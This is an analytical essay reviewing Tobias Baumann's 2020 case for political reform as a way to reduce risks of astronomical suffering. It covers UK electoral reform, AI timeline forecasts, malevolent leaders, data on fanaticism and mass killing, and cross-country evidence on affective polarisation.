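# Tobias Baumann's overview of political reforms to reduce long-term risks

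## What the essay argues, and the case for working on something else

*Improving our political system: An overview* is a short essay that Tobias Baumann published with the Center for Reducing Suffering on 7 July 2020. Baumann co-founded the Center, a small research organisation that studies how to prevent suffering on the largest scale. He wrote for effective altruists, people who use evidence and argument to work out where a given amount of money or effort does the most good. Baumann (2020) asks whether improving politics, which nearly everyone agrees could work better, is a cost-effective project for someone who cares mainly about the very long run.

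Baumann is worried about s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks that the future will contain suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything so far. He fears a populous future that goes terribly for a great many of its inhabitants, who might be animals or artificial minds as well as people. Human extinction is not in itself an s-risk, since a lifeless planet would contain no suffering.

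Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority. The usual argument is that far more individuals may live after us than are alive now, and that their lives don't matter less because they come later.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritise preventing suffering over creating good things. Longtermists need not hold any of these views, and some care most about achieving a large and flourishing civilisation. The Center's main aim is to avoid the worst outcomes, and this difference creates some difficulty for Baumann's argument.

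### From the year 2100 back to parliament

Baumann starts from ignorance. We cannot foresee what the great problems of the future will be, so preparing for any one of them is a gamble. He suggests aiming at a proxy instead, a stand-in that we can do something about: "how well is society working in 2100". A society in good order has a better chance of handling problems that nobody in 2020 had thought of, and a functional political system is one part of good order. (Another, he notes, is moral circle expansion, meaning a widening of the range of beings whose suffering people care about.)

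Baumann concedes in a footnote that a response to some future challenge could be effective by average values and still be bad from a suffering-focused perspective, because most people's values leave out many sentient beings. For example, a well-run parliament could efficiently expand factory farming. He says this may be a reason to work on the values and focus of politics rather than its efficiency. That seems right, and the concession is more important than its place in a footnote suggests.

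He then describes three problems with existing democracies. Excessive polarisation makes compromise harder and erodes trust in public institutions. He calls it a risk factor for s-risks, meaning a condition that makes such a catastrophe more likely or more severe without being one itself. Governments may make systematically poor decisions, through incompetence or bad incentives, which would hamper their response to transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) or to anything else. Politics also favours the short term, either because people misjudge the future or because they do not value future generations much.

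Baumann then doubts his own diagnosis. Complaints about politics are easy to make, and existing democracies may be "quite good in the grand scheme of things". The main danger may be losing them. The wrong people or ideologies could come to dominate and lock in a totalitarian power structure. Past totalitarian regimes were temporary and local, but a stable global dictatorship may become possible, and malevolent traits in its leaders would make it more dangerous. Lock-in can also happen without a dictator. Baumann observes that feudalism outlasted individual medieval kings.

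Protecting democracies can conflict with improving them. For example, a constitution that reformers can easily change is also easy for a would-be autocrat to change. Baumann puts both goals under one heading and does not discuss this conflict.

The remedies he finds most interesting include institutions that represent future generations, prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out depending on a future event, so prices reflect what traders expect) and financial incentives with the same aim. They also include four measures against polarisation that van der Veen analysed in 2020. He warns against a bias towards visible, tangible projects such as voting reform, since political culture may matter as much. People in democracies generally accept that they may not use violence against those they disagree with, but there is no comparable norm yet that they must be charitable to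 opponents or do thorough research before making factual claims.

Baumann acknowledges that little is known about whether such reforms help. Good studies are scarce, experts disagree about which voting method is best, and politics is so complex that a change may backfire unexpectedly. *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions*, a later attempt to map these effects, gives the example of a more liberal society, which might extend its moral concern faster but might also let dangerous information spread more freely.

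Baumann calls improving the political system "a plausible priority area" that "should be on our radar", and he ranks preventing excessive polarisation or malevolent leaders "among the most important priority areas for s-risk reduction". But he considers the area as a whole a top priority only if someone can identify convincing reform proposals that are "both tractable and robustly positive". A reform is tractable if extra effort can be expected to produce real progress, and robustly positive, roughly, if it does good across the many ways things might turn out. Baumann does not claim to have found a proposal that meets both conditions.

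### Too many reformers, too few reforms

The obvious objection is that clever people have worked on political dysfunction for a long time. If it had easy fixes, somebody would have found them and countries would have adopted them, as they adopted checks and balances. The remaining reforms are hard, often because the people who would have to pass them have benefited from the existing rules.

Baumann raises this himself, with Britain as his example. Campaigners there have pressed for voting reform for centuries, yet Westminster still uses first-past-the-post, under which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat. Labour benefited from this system in the 2024 general election. According to Open Britain, a group that campaigns against the system, Labour won 411 seats, 63% of the House of Commons, on 33.7% of the vote, while Reform UK won five seats on 14.3%. Strict proportionality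 would have nearly halved the number of Labour MPs.

Yet a Labour prime minister has now promised to change the system. On 29 September 2026, Andy Burnham used his first party conference speech in office to announce a National Commission on Electoral Reform (Harrison, 2026, *It's happening*). The Electoral Reform Society's campaign page *Back the Plan* quotes him promising to fight the next election with "a manifesto commitment to change the electoral system". Pressure had been building in Parliament, where Icoz (2026), in *Why we need a National Commission on UK electoral reform*, counts 193 MPs who had demanded change. But eight days before the speech, the government was still cautious. Replying to Joan Ruddock's petition, *Set up a National Commission on Electoral Reform*, it said its elections bill was not meant to settle questions about proportional representation, the family of rules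 that give parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes.

By early December none of this had changed electoral law. At the end of November the all-party parliamentary group was still waiting for the national commission to launch, according to the APPG for Fair Elections' *The PM's National Commission announcement, and what has happened since then* (2026). On 2 December Platts (2026), in *How will the national commission on electoral reform work?*, was still asking who would chair it. Some Labour MPs are unenthusiastic, as Politics Home's *Burnham Faces Labour MP Resistence On Electoral Reform* (2026) reported in October. Martin and Symonds (2026), in *Inside Andy Burnham's Plan To Change Britain's Voting System*, expect the issue to split the parliamentary party and point out that voters rejected reform only 15 years ago. Bale (2026), a political scientist, supports proportional representation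 in *Burnham's proposed electoral reform could have unpredictable effects* but is wary of the process, describing electoral reform as a series of compromises between people pursuing their own interests, so that "anything can happen".

Baumann's example therefore still holds, though it is weaker than it was in 2020. Burnham's promise concerns the next manifesto, and the next general election is not due until 2029. Even if everything goes to plan, Britain is unlikely to elect a parliament under new rules before the 2030s.

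The British case also shows that reform can look less intractable and more crowded at the same time, although the two complaints are usually made together. A governing party has at least promised to give up an advantage. But the Electoral Reform Society, Make Votes Matter, Open Britain, a trade-union campaign and a cross-party group of MPs are all pushing for the same commission, and one more campaign group seems unlikely to make much difference.

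Baumann replies that many people can work on reform and still neglect the part of the problem that matters to him. Their incentives, he says, may be poorly suited to solving it. Platts, for example, coordinates the trade-union campaign and objects to first-past-the-post because it let the Conservatives pass laws restricting strikes, an objection that has nothing to do with the long-term future.

He also says that people tend to pick a favourite voting method and then collect one-sided arguments for it. He had given the details some months earlier in a post, *Thoughts on electoral reform* (2020). Two American groups were promoting rival methods. The Center for Election Science favours approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. FairVote favours instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates and the weakest are eliminated one by one.

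Under approval voting, supporting their favourite candidate never hurts a voter, but supporting a second candidate can hurt the first. The reverse is true of instant-runoff voting. According to Baumann, supporters of each method talk a lot about the test it passes and little about the one it fails.

The Center for Election Science's executive director disputed most of this in a reply under the post. He said that the group had begun with no favourite, and that Baumann's own arguments came almost entirely from FairVote. He also denied that the field was crowded, though Baumann notes that several established groups and a large funder, the Hewlett Foundation, are already involved. The director called work on voting methods "extremely underfunded" next to other election reform, and said his organisation had won approval voting in its first American city within a year of its initial funding. He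 has an obvious interest in making this case, but the win is a fact, and it suggests that local reform can be cheap even where national reform is not.

*The most neglected intervention in effective altruism*, a more recent Effective Altruism Forum post, makes the narrower claim that effective altruists in particular have paid little attention to electoral reform. Its author admits that the case for the reform's importance is "somewhat speculative". The claim about neglect may well be true, but it does not answer the objection, since effective altruists can neglect a cause because enough other people already work on it.

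Baumann's reply makes a decent case for research and a weaker one for campaigning. If proportional representation does reduce polarisation, it will do so whether its supporters wanted calmer politics or stronger unions. Motives matter more when reformers have to decide between systems, because they may choose the wrong one and be stuck with it. One commenter on the earlier post pointed out that countries so rarely change their voting rules that a second-best system might last a century.

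In Britain the choice is still open. The all-party group wants the commission to begin by deciding what criteria a voting system should meet. Someone with good evidence about polarisation or extremist leaders could argue that the criteria should cover them. This would take very little effort, and no existing campaign has much reason to do it.

### If transformative AI comes first

Baumann raises the other serious objection in his first footnote and doesn't answer it. He writes that one could reject the whole approach because "pivotal events such as transformative AGI might happen soon", in which case effort should go towards those events instead. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.) If the decisive events are over by 2030, the state of society in 2100 is a poor target.

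That was easier to leave in a footnote in 2020 than it is now. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all the contributors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Others expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, though he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasts are for somewhat different milestones, but the gap between them is wide enough to change what a political reformer should do.

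If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, most of Baumann's remedies would come too late, including British electoral reform, almost any new constitutional body, and a slow improvement in political manners. Politics would still matter a great deal, because the forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and whether there is one depends partly on governments. But the useful work would be on existing governments, particularly who holds office over the next two years, whether courts and legislatures can restrain them, and whether rival parties can still agree on something in an emergency. Baumann's concern about malevolent leaders would remain highly relevant, because whoever is in power when such AI arrives might be able to stay there.

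Erdil's median would give reforms more time to work. A voting reform passed around 2030 would have perhaps two or three parliamentary terms to change how parties treat each other. Institutions for future generations could get past the disputes over their founding and gain some authority. Even then, there is a real chance that time runs out early, which counts against projects that produce benefits only after decades.

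The best way to repair Baumann's argument is probably to change its target date to the arrival of transformative AI. If we do not know when that will be, we should aim for society to be working well when it happens. This keeps his reasoning about preparing for unforeseeable problems and favours whatever can be done quickly.

### What the Center says now

Baumann has made small revisions to the essay since 2020. In an early abstract, he wrote that there had been no attempt at a systematic review of the cause, but in the current text he writes only that he is not aware of one. The softer wording is wiser, since effective altruists had been discussing the subject for years. In *Cause: Better political systems and policy making*, Hilton (2016) had already proposed working on it and called for more research.

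The current text also refers readers to two later books, Baumann's own *Avoiding the Worst* and Magnus Vinding's *Reasoned Politics* (2022). One part of Vinding's book covers reducing suffering in politics. It begins with a chapter on suffering reduction as a core value, which addresses the question about values that Baumann had left in a footnote.

The Center for Reducing Suffering now has a page on institutions as well. It is unsigned and undated, so its views should not be attributed to Baumann, and its tone is much more confident than his. To strengthen democracy, the Center suggests moving towards proportional representation and parliamentarism, reinforcing checks and balances, creating formal mechanisms to consider future generations and nonhuman beings, and experimenting with voting reform and citizens' assemblies (groups of citizens chosen by lot who study an issue, deliberate and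 make recommendations). It would also encourage peaceful transitions to democracy, whereas Baumann advised concentrating on existing liberal democracies because he thought his readers were in no position to influence a country like China.

The Center also treats the slowness of political change as a reason to work on reform. Institutional reforms tend to last, so the few that succeed go on having effects long after the reformers have left. That is a fair answer to people who complain that reform is rare, but it also means that a bad reform can do harm for longer. Some of the Center's suggestions address this problem. Pilot programmes let a government test a policy before committing to it, and sunset clauses make a law expire unless legislators renew it.

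The Center is less convincing on tractability. It says that the reforms most likely to work are incremental and acceptable to a wide range of people. Pilot programmes fit that description, but proportional representation has so far had trouble fitting it in Britain. It is also hard to imagine a country with a powerful elected president moving to parliamentarism through small, widely accepted steps.

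## How political failure could lead to extreme suffering

Political reform matters to someone with Baumann's priorities only if bad politics makes s-risks more likely. Nobody can show that directly, because no s-risk has happened and the scenarios people describe depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. In 2019, Baumann addressed this problem in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* by looking for risk factors instead of guessing at particular catastrophes. The idea comes from disaster planning, where bad government can worsen a flood it didn't cause by slowing the rescue.

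*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* compares risk factors for extreme suffering to those in medicine, where some make people prone to one particular disease and others to a whole range of them. Political dysfunction seems to be the broad kind, since it could also worsen the risk of extinction or the suffering of people alive today. This gives Baumann many allies, but it also helps explain why the field is crowded. The comparison makes his risk factors seem somewhat better supported than they are. Doctors find risk factors by following thousands of patients, but there is only one future, so his rest on argument alone.

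In 2019, Baumann listed four risk factors for s-risks, which are risks of extreme suffering. The first is advanced technology, especially if it lets civilisation spread through space or run minds on computers. The others are a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, weak security against people who want to do harm, and polarisation.

### From polarisation to suffering

Baumann is concerned with severe polarisation, in which powerful actors share few or no values and have no understanding of each other's point of view. He adds that different values alone need not be a problem, since people who are unsure of their own morality may tolerate other people's.

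Suppose that computers can run minds that feel pain, and that protecting those minds has become one party's cause. (This example is invented, but it follows the steps of Baumann's argument.) When the other party wins power, it ignores the cause, along with everything else its opponents want. A small change to the software might prevent most of the pain with almost no drawbacks, but the parties are too hostile to agree on it in exchange for something else. Their hostility may then escalate into open conflict, which makes the worst outcomes more likely. The further apart people's values are, the greater the chance that some powerful group wants to hurt others out of hatred, sadism or revenge.

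Researchers distinguish incidental suffering, which is a by-product of pursuing something else, from agential suffering, which somebody inflicts on purpose. Ignored concerns and failed bargains lead to incidental suffering, while conflict and hatred lead mostly to agential suffering. The route to incidental suffering is more plausible because legislatures already ignore concerns and fail to strike bargains. The route to agential suffering requires much more, since most voters who despise the other party do not want to torture its members, and the future actors Baumann has in mind might be rival states or AI systems rather than parties. A reform that made party politics friendlier would therefore help mostly by saving compromises that would otherwise fail, and its effect on deliberate cruelty is much harder to predict.

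### Why the combination matters

Baumann guesses that a world with all four risk factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a society can partly make up for one failing if it works well in other ways. If few people care about suffering but politics still produces fair compromises, those few may get enough of what they want to prevent the worst outcomes. Basic rules against deliberately harming others would help even where people disagree about everything else.

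Some invented figures illustrate what this means for a reformer. Suppose polarisation alone creates a 0.1% chance of an s-risk, weak security alone also creates a 0.1% chance, and the two together create a 0.5% chance. If security is weak, removing polarisation cuts the chance by 0.4 percentage points, from 0.5% to 0.1%. If security is good, removing polarisation cuts it by at most 0.1 points. If p is the probability that security will be weak, the expected reduction is at most 0.4p + 0.1(1 − p) points, which is 0.25 points when p is 50%.

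So the more we expect to go wrong elsewhere, the stronger the case for calming politics. But fixing security in a polarised world would also gain 0.4 points, and fixing both would gain only 0.5, so whichever we fix first brings most of the benefit. If Baumann is right about superlinearity, people should start with whichever factor is easiest to fix, and the argument doesn't imply that this is politics.

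Technology is closer to a precondition than to one factor among four, because without it the amount of possible suffering is limited however badly people behave. Baumann concludes only that technology increases how much is at stake, not that it is bad in itself.

A stable dictatorship does not fit the 2019 list well. It could be among the worst outcomes if the wrong person were in charge, yet it might have excellent security and, with all dissenters imprisoned or dead, no visible polarisation.

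### Malevolent leaders

Baumann took up that case with David Althaus in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (April 2020). They use four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellians manipulate and deceive people for their own ends. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, and sadists enjoy other people's pain. Mild versions of these traits are common, so Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" only if they have at least some of the traits very strongly. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

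Such people often want power badly, and their traits may help them get it, especially during a revolution or a collapse of the state, when anyone reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage. They can also be hard to spot. Truman, for example, met Stalin and believed that he would keep his agreements. Most studies of psychopaths use prisoners, but a cruel person with good self-control may never be prosecuted or see a therapist.

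Until now, even the worst regimes have had ways of ending. Althaus and co-authors point out in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (February 2026) that Stalin and Mao held power until they died, while foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Advanced technology could prevent both. A ruler whose mind ran on a computer might never die, and one who controlled the whole Earth would have no foreign enemies. Revolt never toppled the most totalitarian regimes, and AI surveillance would make it even harder. Althaus and Baumann regard such a dictatorship as a significant s-risk because nobody would be left to restrain the dictator's sadism.

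A dictator might not need to control the whole Earth to cause extreme suffering. In his 2019 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann worried that if defence became much easier than attack, outsiders could no longer deter a regime from doing terrible things inside its own territory. North Korea's nuclear weapons already give it some of this protection. Althaus and co-authors add that if civilisation spreads through space, fanatics who controlled just 1% of it could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

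All this is speculative, as its proponents know. Althaus and Baumann also list more ordinary ways malevolent leaders could damage the future, such as spreading extremism, starting wars, taking reckless gambles in a crisis and undermining trust in institutions. They call the evidence for these links "fairly weak" and are only somewhat confident in them.

Biographers know what a ruler went on to do, so they will find more signs of malevolence in one who caused a disaster than in an equally nasty one who didn't. Power may also make people crueller than they were when they gained it. Comparing rulers of the same regime is more useful than relying on biographies. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. The comparison is imperfect because they governed a different country from the one Stalin took over, but it is hard to believe that Stalin's character made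 no difference.

In their paper, Althaus and Baumann are surprisingly lukewarm about political ways of stopping malevolent leaders, given how highly Baumann ranks such leaders among s-risk priorities. They think democracies probably select better leaders than other systems, and that stability keeps out people who thrive on upheaval, but they note that many others already work on both. Within democracies, they would like less polarisation and more reward for cooperation between parties, with electoral reform as one possible means. They favour having more women in power, since men are more likely to have strong dark traits. In a footnote, they point out that choosing officials by lot would admit malevolent people only in proportion to their share of the population, which may be better than a contest that favours the ruthless.

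They suspect that many of the promising political measures already exist, such as checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy. They put more effort into arguing for personality tests that a clever liar could not cheat. Nobody has such a test, and a government that did could misuse it by declaring its opponents psychopaths. For political reformers, this mostly means defending existing limits on leaders, which are worth more than most new ideas for choosing leaders.

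### Is the danger dictatorship or fanaticism?

In an appendix, Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individuals' personalities. They focused on personality largely because tens of millions of people were already fighting dangerous ideologies. Baumann goes further in a footnote to his overview, suggesting that totalitarian regimes are not necessarily a large s-risk and that the danger may come mostly from extremist ideologies that make conflicts worse. Such ideologies are distinct from tight government control or a lack of elections, though in practice they may go together.

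Reformers should protect constitutions if the risk of extreme suffering depends mainly on the form of government. If it depends mainly on ideology, they should worry more about what people believe and how they treat their opponents, even in a country with a sound constitution.

The fanaticism essay is the most serious attempt to test the point. Althaus and co-authors define ideological fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. They collected episodes of mass violence since 1800 and sorted those that each killed more than 500,000 people, about 253 million in all, first by type of regime and then by motive.

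| Responsible for the deaths | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 | 30% |
| Democracies | under 8 | under 3% |
| Fanatical actors, under any regime | 174 | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors, under any regime | 40 | 16% |

Fanaticism and totalitarianism mostly describe the same events, since 138 million of the deaths caused by fanatics occurred under totalitarian regimes. Another 36 million deaths involve fanatics without a totalitarian state, and 15 million involve a totalitarian state not classed as fanatical. Fanaticism's share of deaths is nine percentage points higher than totalitarianism's, but relabelling a few events could reverse the order.

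The labels are matters of judgement. Althaus and co-authors considered fanaticism one of the handful of most important causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities, but they say they are not historians and are unsure about many of the classifications. They also count only intentional killing. They include Stalin's famine in Ukraine because they think he deliberately made it worse, but exclude the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, and famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million. Someone who included the Indian famines and blamed Britain's parliamentary government for them would get a far higher figure for democracies. However, the total for the Taiping Rebellion, a religious war in nineteenth-century China, includes deaths from hunger and disease, which made up perhaps half of it.

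Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, puts deaths in mass killings of civilians since 1900 at between 80 and 200 million, so even the total is uncertain. Few people lived in democracies for much of that period, so democracies' small share of the deaths does not prove that they killed at a low rate.

The broad finding holds up against most of these objections. The Second World War, Stalin's rule, Mao's rule and the Taiping Rebellion account for well over half the deaths in the ten worst cases, and fanaticism played a part in all four. But the figures don't separate the effect of fanaticism from that of dictatorship, so Althaus and co-authors rely on the order of events to do so. Hitler, Lenin and Mao were fanatics years before they took power, and they built totalitarian states because their plans required them. Fanatical authoritarian regimes were also disproportionately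 destructive compared with other authoritarian regimes. This comparison is probably the best support for Baumann's footnote, since it is between governments of roughly the same type.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay disputes the whole approach, arguing that the Mongols and the European colonisers committed some of history's greatest atrocities because they were much stronger than their victims, and that ideology is often incidental. A reply defending the essay says that a mere conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever and can be bargained with. That is a good reply for s-risks. The commenter also argues that the values of whoever holds power may change, so spreading power out is safer than relying on its holders to be kind. This point is harder to dismiss. It is an old argument for constitutional government, and it holds even if fanaticism caused most of the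 past killing.

### What past deaths say about future suffering

Althaus and co-authors use deaths because deaths are easier to count, but they acknowledge that deaths are a poor measure of suffering. They note that North Korea has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades while keeping most of its 26 million people in misery.

They leave out accidental deaths because, they argue, disease and hunger will matter less as technology improves, and the future will depend more and more on what powerful people want for its own sake. Intentional killing is some evidence of what people want. This is reasonable if the main danger is agential suffering, but they assume that it is. A civilisation that caused vast suffering as a by-product, without hating anybody, would not show up in data on intentional killing.

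A survey in six countries examined whether people might want eternal suffering for its own sake. Of 3,082 respondents, 1,084 met the inclusion criteria. Among these, 11 to 14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan endorsed all three of these views in separate answers: that we should create hell if it did not exist, that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19 to 25%. Agreement correlated moderately with sadism and fanatical attitudes.

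These numbers are alarming, but the sample was online and unrepresentative, many people contradicted themselves from one question to the next, and it is easy to condemn imaginary villains. The British and American results also suggest that a country can contain many people with such views without acting on them. Institutions are probably part of the reason, which makes it hard to treat the form of government as a side issue.

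Ideology can make people want to do harm, and the form of government affects whether they can. Polarisation links the two because it can help extremists gain power. In Germany, the combined vote share of the Communists and Nazis rose from 13% in 1928 to 56% by 1933, and each side's violence helped to justify the other's. Althaus and co-authors stress that Western politics today is nowhere near this polarised, though they see milder versions of the same spiral.

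They also note that democracy scores from V-Dem, a research project that rates how democratic countries are, have been falling since about 2004, after rising through the 1990s. Freedom House, an American organisation that publishes similar ratings, reported in 2025 that global freedom had declined for the nineteenth consecutive year. Most authoritarian states never become totalitarian, so this decline is a long way from lock-in. It still matters because an autocrat who wants total control can build on existing means of control, whereas someone starting from a democracy must first dismantle courts and elections and overcome people's expectations.

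Althaus and co-authors still think that work on AI offers more leverage than political reform. None of the political measures they considered does exceptionally well on importance, tractability and neglectedness together. They consider measures aimed at AI more neglected and possibly more urgent, since they think transformative AI could arrive by 2030. Such AI might let a small group of fanatics do enormous harm without controlling a state. They would therefore restrict fanatical regimes' access to advanced chips, protect AI models from theft, guard against AI-enabled coups and try to give AI systems a decent character.

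This ranking rests on judgement rather than calculation, and Althaus and co-authors accept that the division is partly artificial. Export controls, for instance, are government policy, and a government captured by fanatics would not use them to keep AI from fanatics. The ranking is also a weak argument against keeping the American government, which oversees most of the leading AI companies, within the law.

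### Good government for whom?

The essay's data also leave out animals. Althaus and co-authors give methodological and practical reasons for this, but they describe factory farming as arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. By their figure, it kills hundreds of billions of animals a year. It flourishes in stable democracies, without needing a dictator or a fanatic, because people want cheap meat and governments let farmers supply it.

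This strengthens Baumann's concession that efficient government can serve bad values. If companies one day create artificial minds that can suffer, a calm and competent parliament might regulate the industry in the interests of customers and shareholders, and the resulting suffering could be worse than any atrocity in the data.

In his work on risk factors, Baumann thinks that where politics produces fair compromises, even a low level of concern for suffering could do a lot to reduce it, and better technology may make the suffering easier to avoid. His example is better methods of stunning animals before slaughter. But stunning requires little sacrifice and leaves the number of animals killed unchanged. Compromise works best for a minority when the majority has to give up little, and nobody knows how much it would have to give up to prevent the worst futures. Baumann also notes that spreading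 compassion might increase agential s-risks. Presumably this is because someone who cares about more beings is easier to blackmail with threats against them.

The Center for Reducing Suffering tries to avoid the problem by calling for "healthier, wiser, more moral institutions". This makes the right values part of the goal, but people disagree about what would make an institution more moral, and most voters would not put the welfare of animals such as chickens first.

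Vinding gives a more useful answer in *Reasoned Politics*, which opens with what he calls a two-step ideal. People first work out which values politics should serve, and only then ask which policies would serve them best. Under this rule, anyone recommending "better decision-making" would have to say whom it would be better for. A commission on electoral reform, for instance, would have to decide whether to consider the interests of beings who can't vote.

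Stating values openly does not change them and may make agreement harder. A farmer, a food-safety inspector and an animal advocate can all support the same slaughterhouse rule for different reasons. If they first had to settle whether animals matter as much as people, they might never agree on the rule.

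## Whether the proposed reforms reduce polarisation

Baumann ranks preventing excessive polarisation among the most important ways to reduce s-risks, so the reforms he points to ought to reduce it. Researchers have mostly studied affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust of people who support the other party, as distinct from disagreement over policy. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A person's polarisation score is the gap between their rating of their own party and their ratings of the others.

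### Where hostility has grown

Baumann cited a 2020 working paper for the claim that affective polarisation had risen in some countries but not in others. The published version, *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024), used 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies. The United States had the steepest rise. In 1978 the average American partisan rated their own side 27.4 points above the other, and by 2020 the gap was 56.3. The table lists the paper's estimates of the change in each country, in points per decade, beside the country's voting system.

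| Country | Voting system for the lower house | Whole period | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | First-past-the-post | +5.6 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | Proportional | +5.1 | +0.4 |
| France | Two rounds | +2.6 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | Proportional | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| Canada | First-past-the-post | +1.5 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | Proportional since 1996 | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Japan | Mixed since 1996 | −0.3 | +6.6 |
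| Australia | Instant-runoff | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Britain | First-past-the-post | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Norway | Proportional | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | Proportional | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Germany | Proportional | −3.7 | −2.4 |

These figures are rough because the survey questions differ between countries and some of the trends are based on very few surveys (three, in Japan's case, after 2000). In the later period, only the American rise and the German fall are statistically distinguishable from no change.

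The trend in hostility differs between these countries, which makes national causes more plausible. A uniform rise would have pointed to something they share, above all the internet, and changing one country's voting rules would then have seemed unlikely to help. Boxell and colleagues found that polarisation did not rise faster in countries where more people came to get their news online, or where inequality grew more. The strongest association was with polarisation among political elites. Twelve countries are too few to settle the matter, though, and Gidron, Adams and Horne found no consistent evidence that ideological distance between party elites drives dislike among voters. They found more hostility where unemployment was high, which would make reducing unemployment a better approach than changing constitutions.

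The gap between people's ratings of their own party and of other parties can also stay the same while both ratings fall. Someone who used to give their own party 80 and the others 40, and now gives them 70 and 30, is as polarised as before but likes every party less. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025) found that something like this has happened in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, which covers 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. People's ratings of their own party gradually fell in eleven of the twelve countries, and their ratings of other parties fell in nine. In recent elections in six countries, including Britain, Canada and the United States, dislike of other parties outweighed liking for one's own. For someone worried about hatred, how much people dislike other parties matters more than the size of the gap.

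In American face-to-face and telephone interviews, the average thermometer rating of the other party fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports these figures but cautions that a low rating is not proof of hatred. People may be thinking of party leaders when they answer, and it may be reasonable to feel cooler towards a party that has moved further from your views.

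The evidence is thinner outside the rich democracies. Cruz, Larreguy and Tiburcio (2025), in *Political Polarisation*, report that V-Dem's ratings show polarisation rising in nearly every region over the past two decades. Those ratings rely on experts' judgement, so they don't measure the same thing as feeling thermometers, which ask people how warmly they feel towards each party. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) points out that many countries have no survey estimates of affective polarisation.

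### Four reforms from a student thesis

For remedies, Baumann relied on a bachelor's thesis, van der Veen's *Changing discourse* (2020), which compares proportional representation, compulsory voting, public service broadcasting and citizens' assemblies. Van der Veen concluded that the best choice depends on the country, but that assemblies look the most promising in general because they bring opposing groups into contact. Baumann shared the thesis on the Effective Altruism Forum. His summary in a comment there, which is still fair six years later, was that the four reforms seem compelling and fairly tractable but the evidence for their effects is often weak.

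Proportional representation is supposed to reduce polarisation by making parties depend on each other. A party that rarely wins a majority alone needs coalition partners, so its leaders have a reason not to insult people they may have to govern with. Losing an election also matters less if the losers keep some influence. Cruz and colleagues cite work by Peskowitz and Szewczyk, who found that legislatures were less polarised under proportional systems than under majoritarian ones. This finding is a correlation and concerns legislators rather than voters.

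The twelve-country figures allow a crude check of whether voters polarise less under proportional representation. After 2000, the gap grew by an average of 1.4 points per decade in the six proportional countries and 3.9 points in the five majoritarian ones, leaving out Japan, which has a mixed system. Without the United States, the majoritarian average drops to about 2.5, and with so few countries the remaining difference could easily be chance. Switzerland, which is proportional, had the second-steepest rise over the whole period. Of the twelve, only New Zealand switched from first-past-the-post to proportional representation during the decades surveyed. Its gap seems to have shrunk before 2000 and grown afterwards, though neither trend is distinguishable from zero.

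Proportional systems also let extremist parties into parliament. Reform UK's 14.3% of the British vote in 2024 would have earned it about 93 seats instead of five. Its voters would have had less reason to feel cheated, but the additional MPs would have meant more conflict with everyone else. It is hard to say which effect would have been larger.

Supporters of compulsory voting argue that it changes whom parties try to win over. Parties often enrage their own supporters to get them to the polls, which has little point if those supporters have to vote anyway. It then makes more sense to court people with weak loyalties who would otherwise have stayed at home. Direct evidence is scarce, and Cruz and colleagues' review of institutional reforms covers primaries and proportional representation but not compulsory voting. Australia has had compulsory voting for about a century and has one of the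 flattest trends in the table. Belgium also has it, and *Towards global equity in political polarization research* lists Belgium among the countries with little affective polarisation. The same paper puts Türkiye among the most polarised, and voting is compulsory there too, at least formally.

Public service broadcasting could help by giving supporters of every party the same news, from a broadcaster that does not need to provoke outrage to sell advertising. Boxell and colleagues found that polarisation tended to rise faster where more private 24-hour news channels had appeared, but the association was not statistically significant. Britain and Germany, the only two countries in the table without a rise after 2000, both have large public broadcasters, but so do Denmark, Sweden and Japan, where polarisation rose. A public broadcaster can only supply common facts to people who trust it, and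 where one party's voters regard it as the other party's mouthpiece, increasing its budget may worsen polarisation.

Citizens' assemblies have better evidence, though most of it is indirect. An assembly makes people work through an issue with strangers they might normally avoid. Cruz and colleagues conclude that such structured contact can substantially reduce hostility. Their examples include online deliberation in the United States and a trial in India in which playing on mixed-caste cricket teams reduced caste bias.

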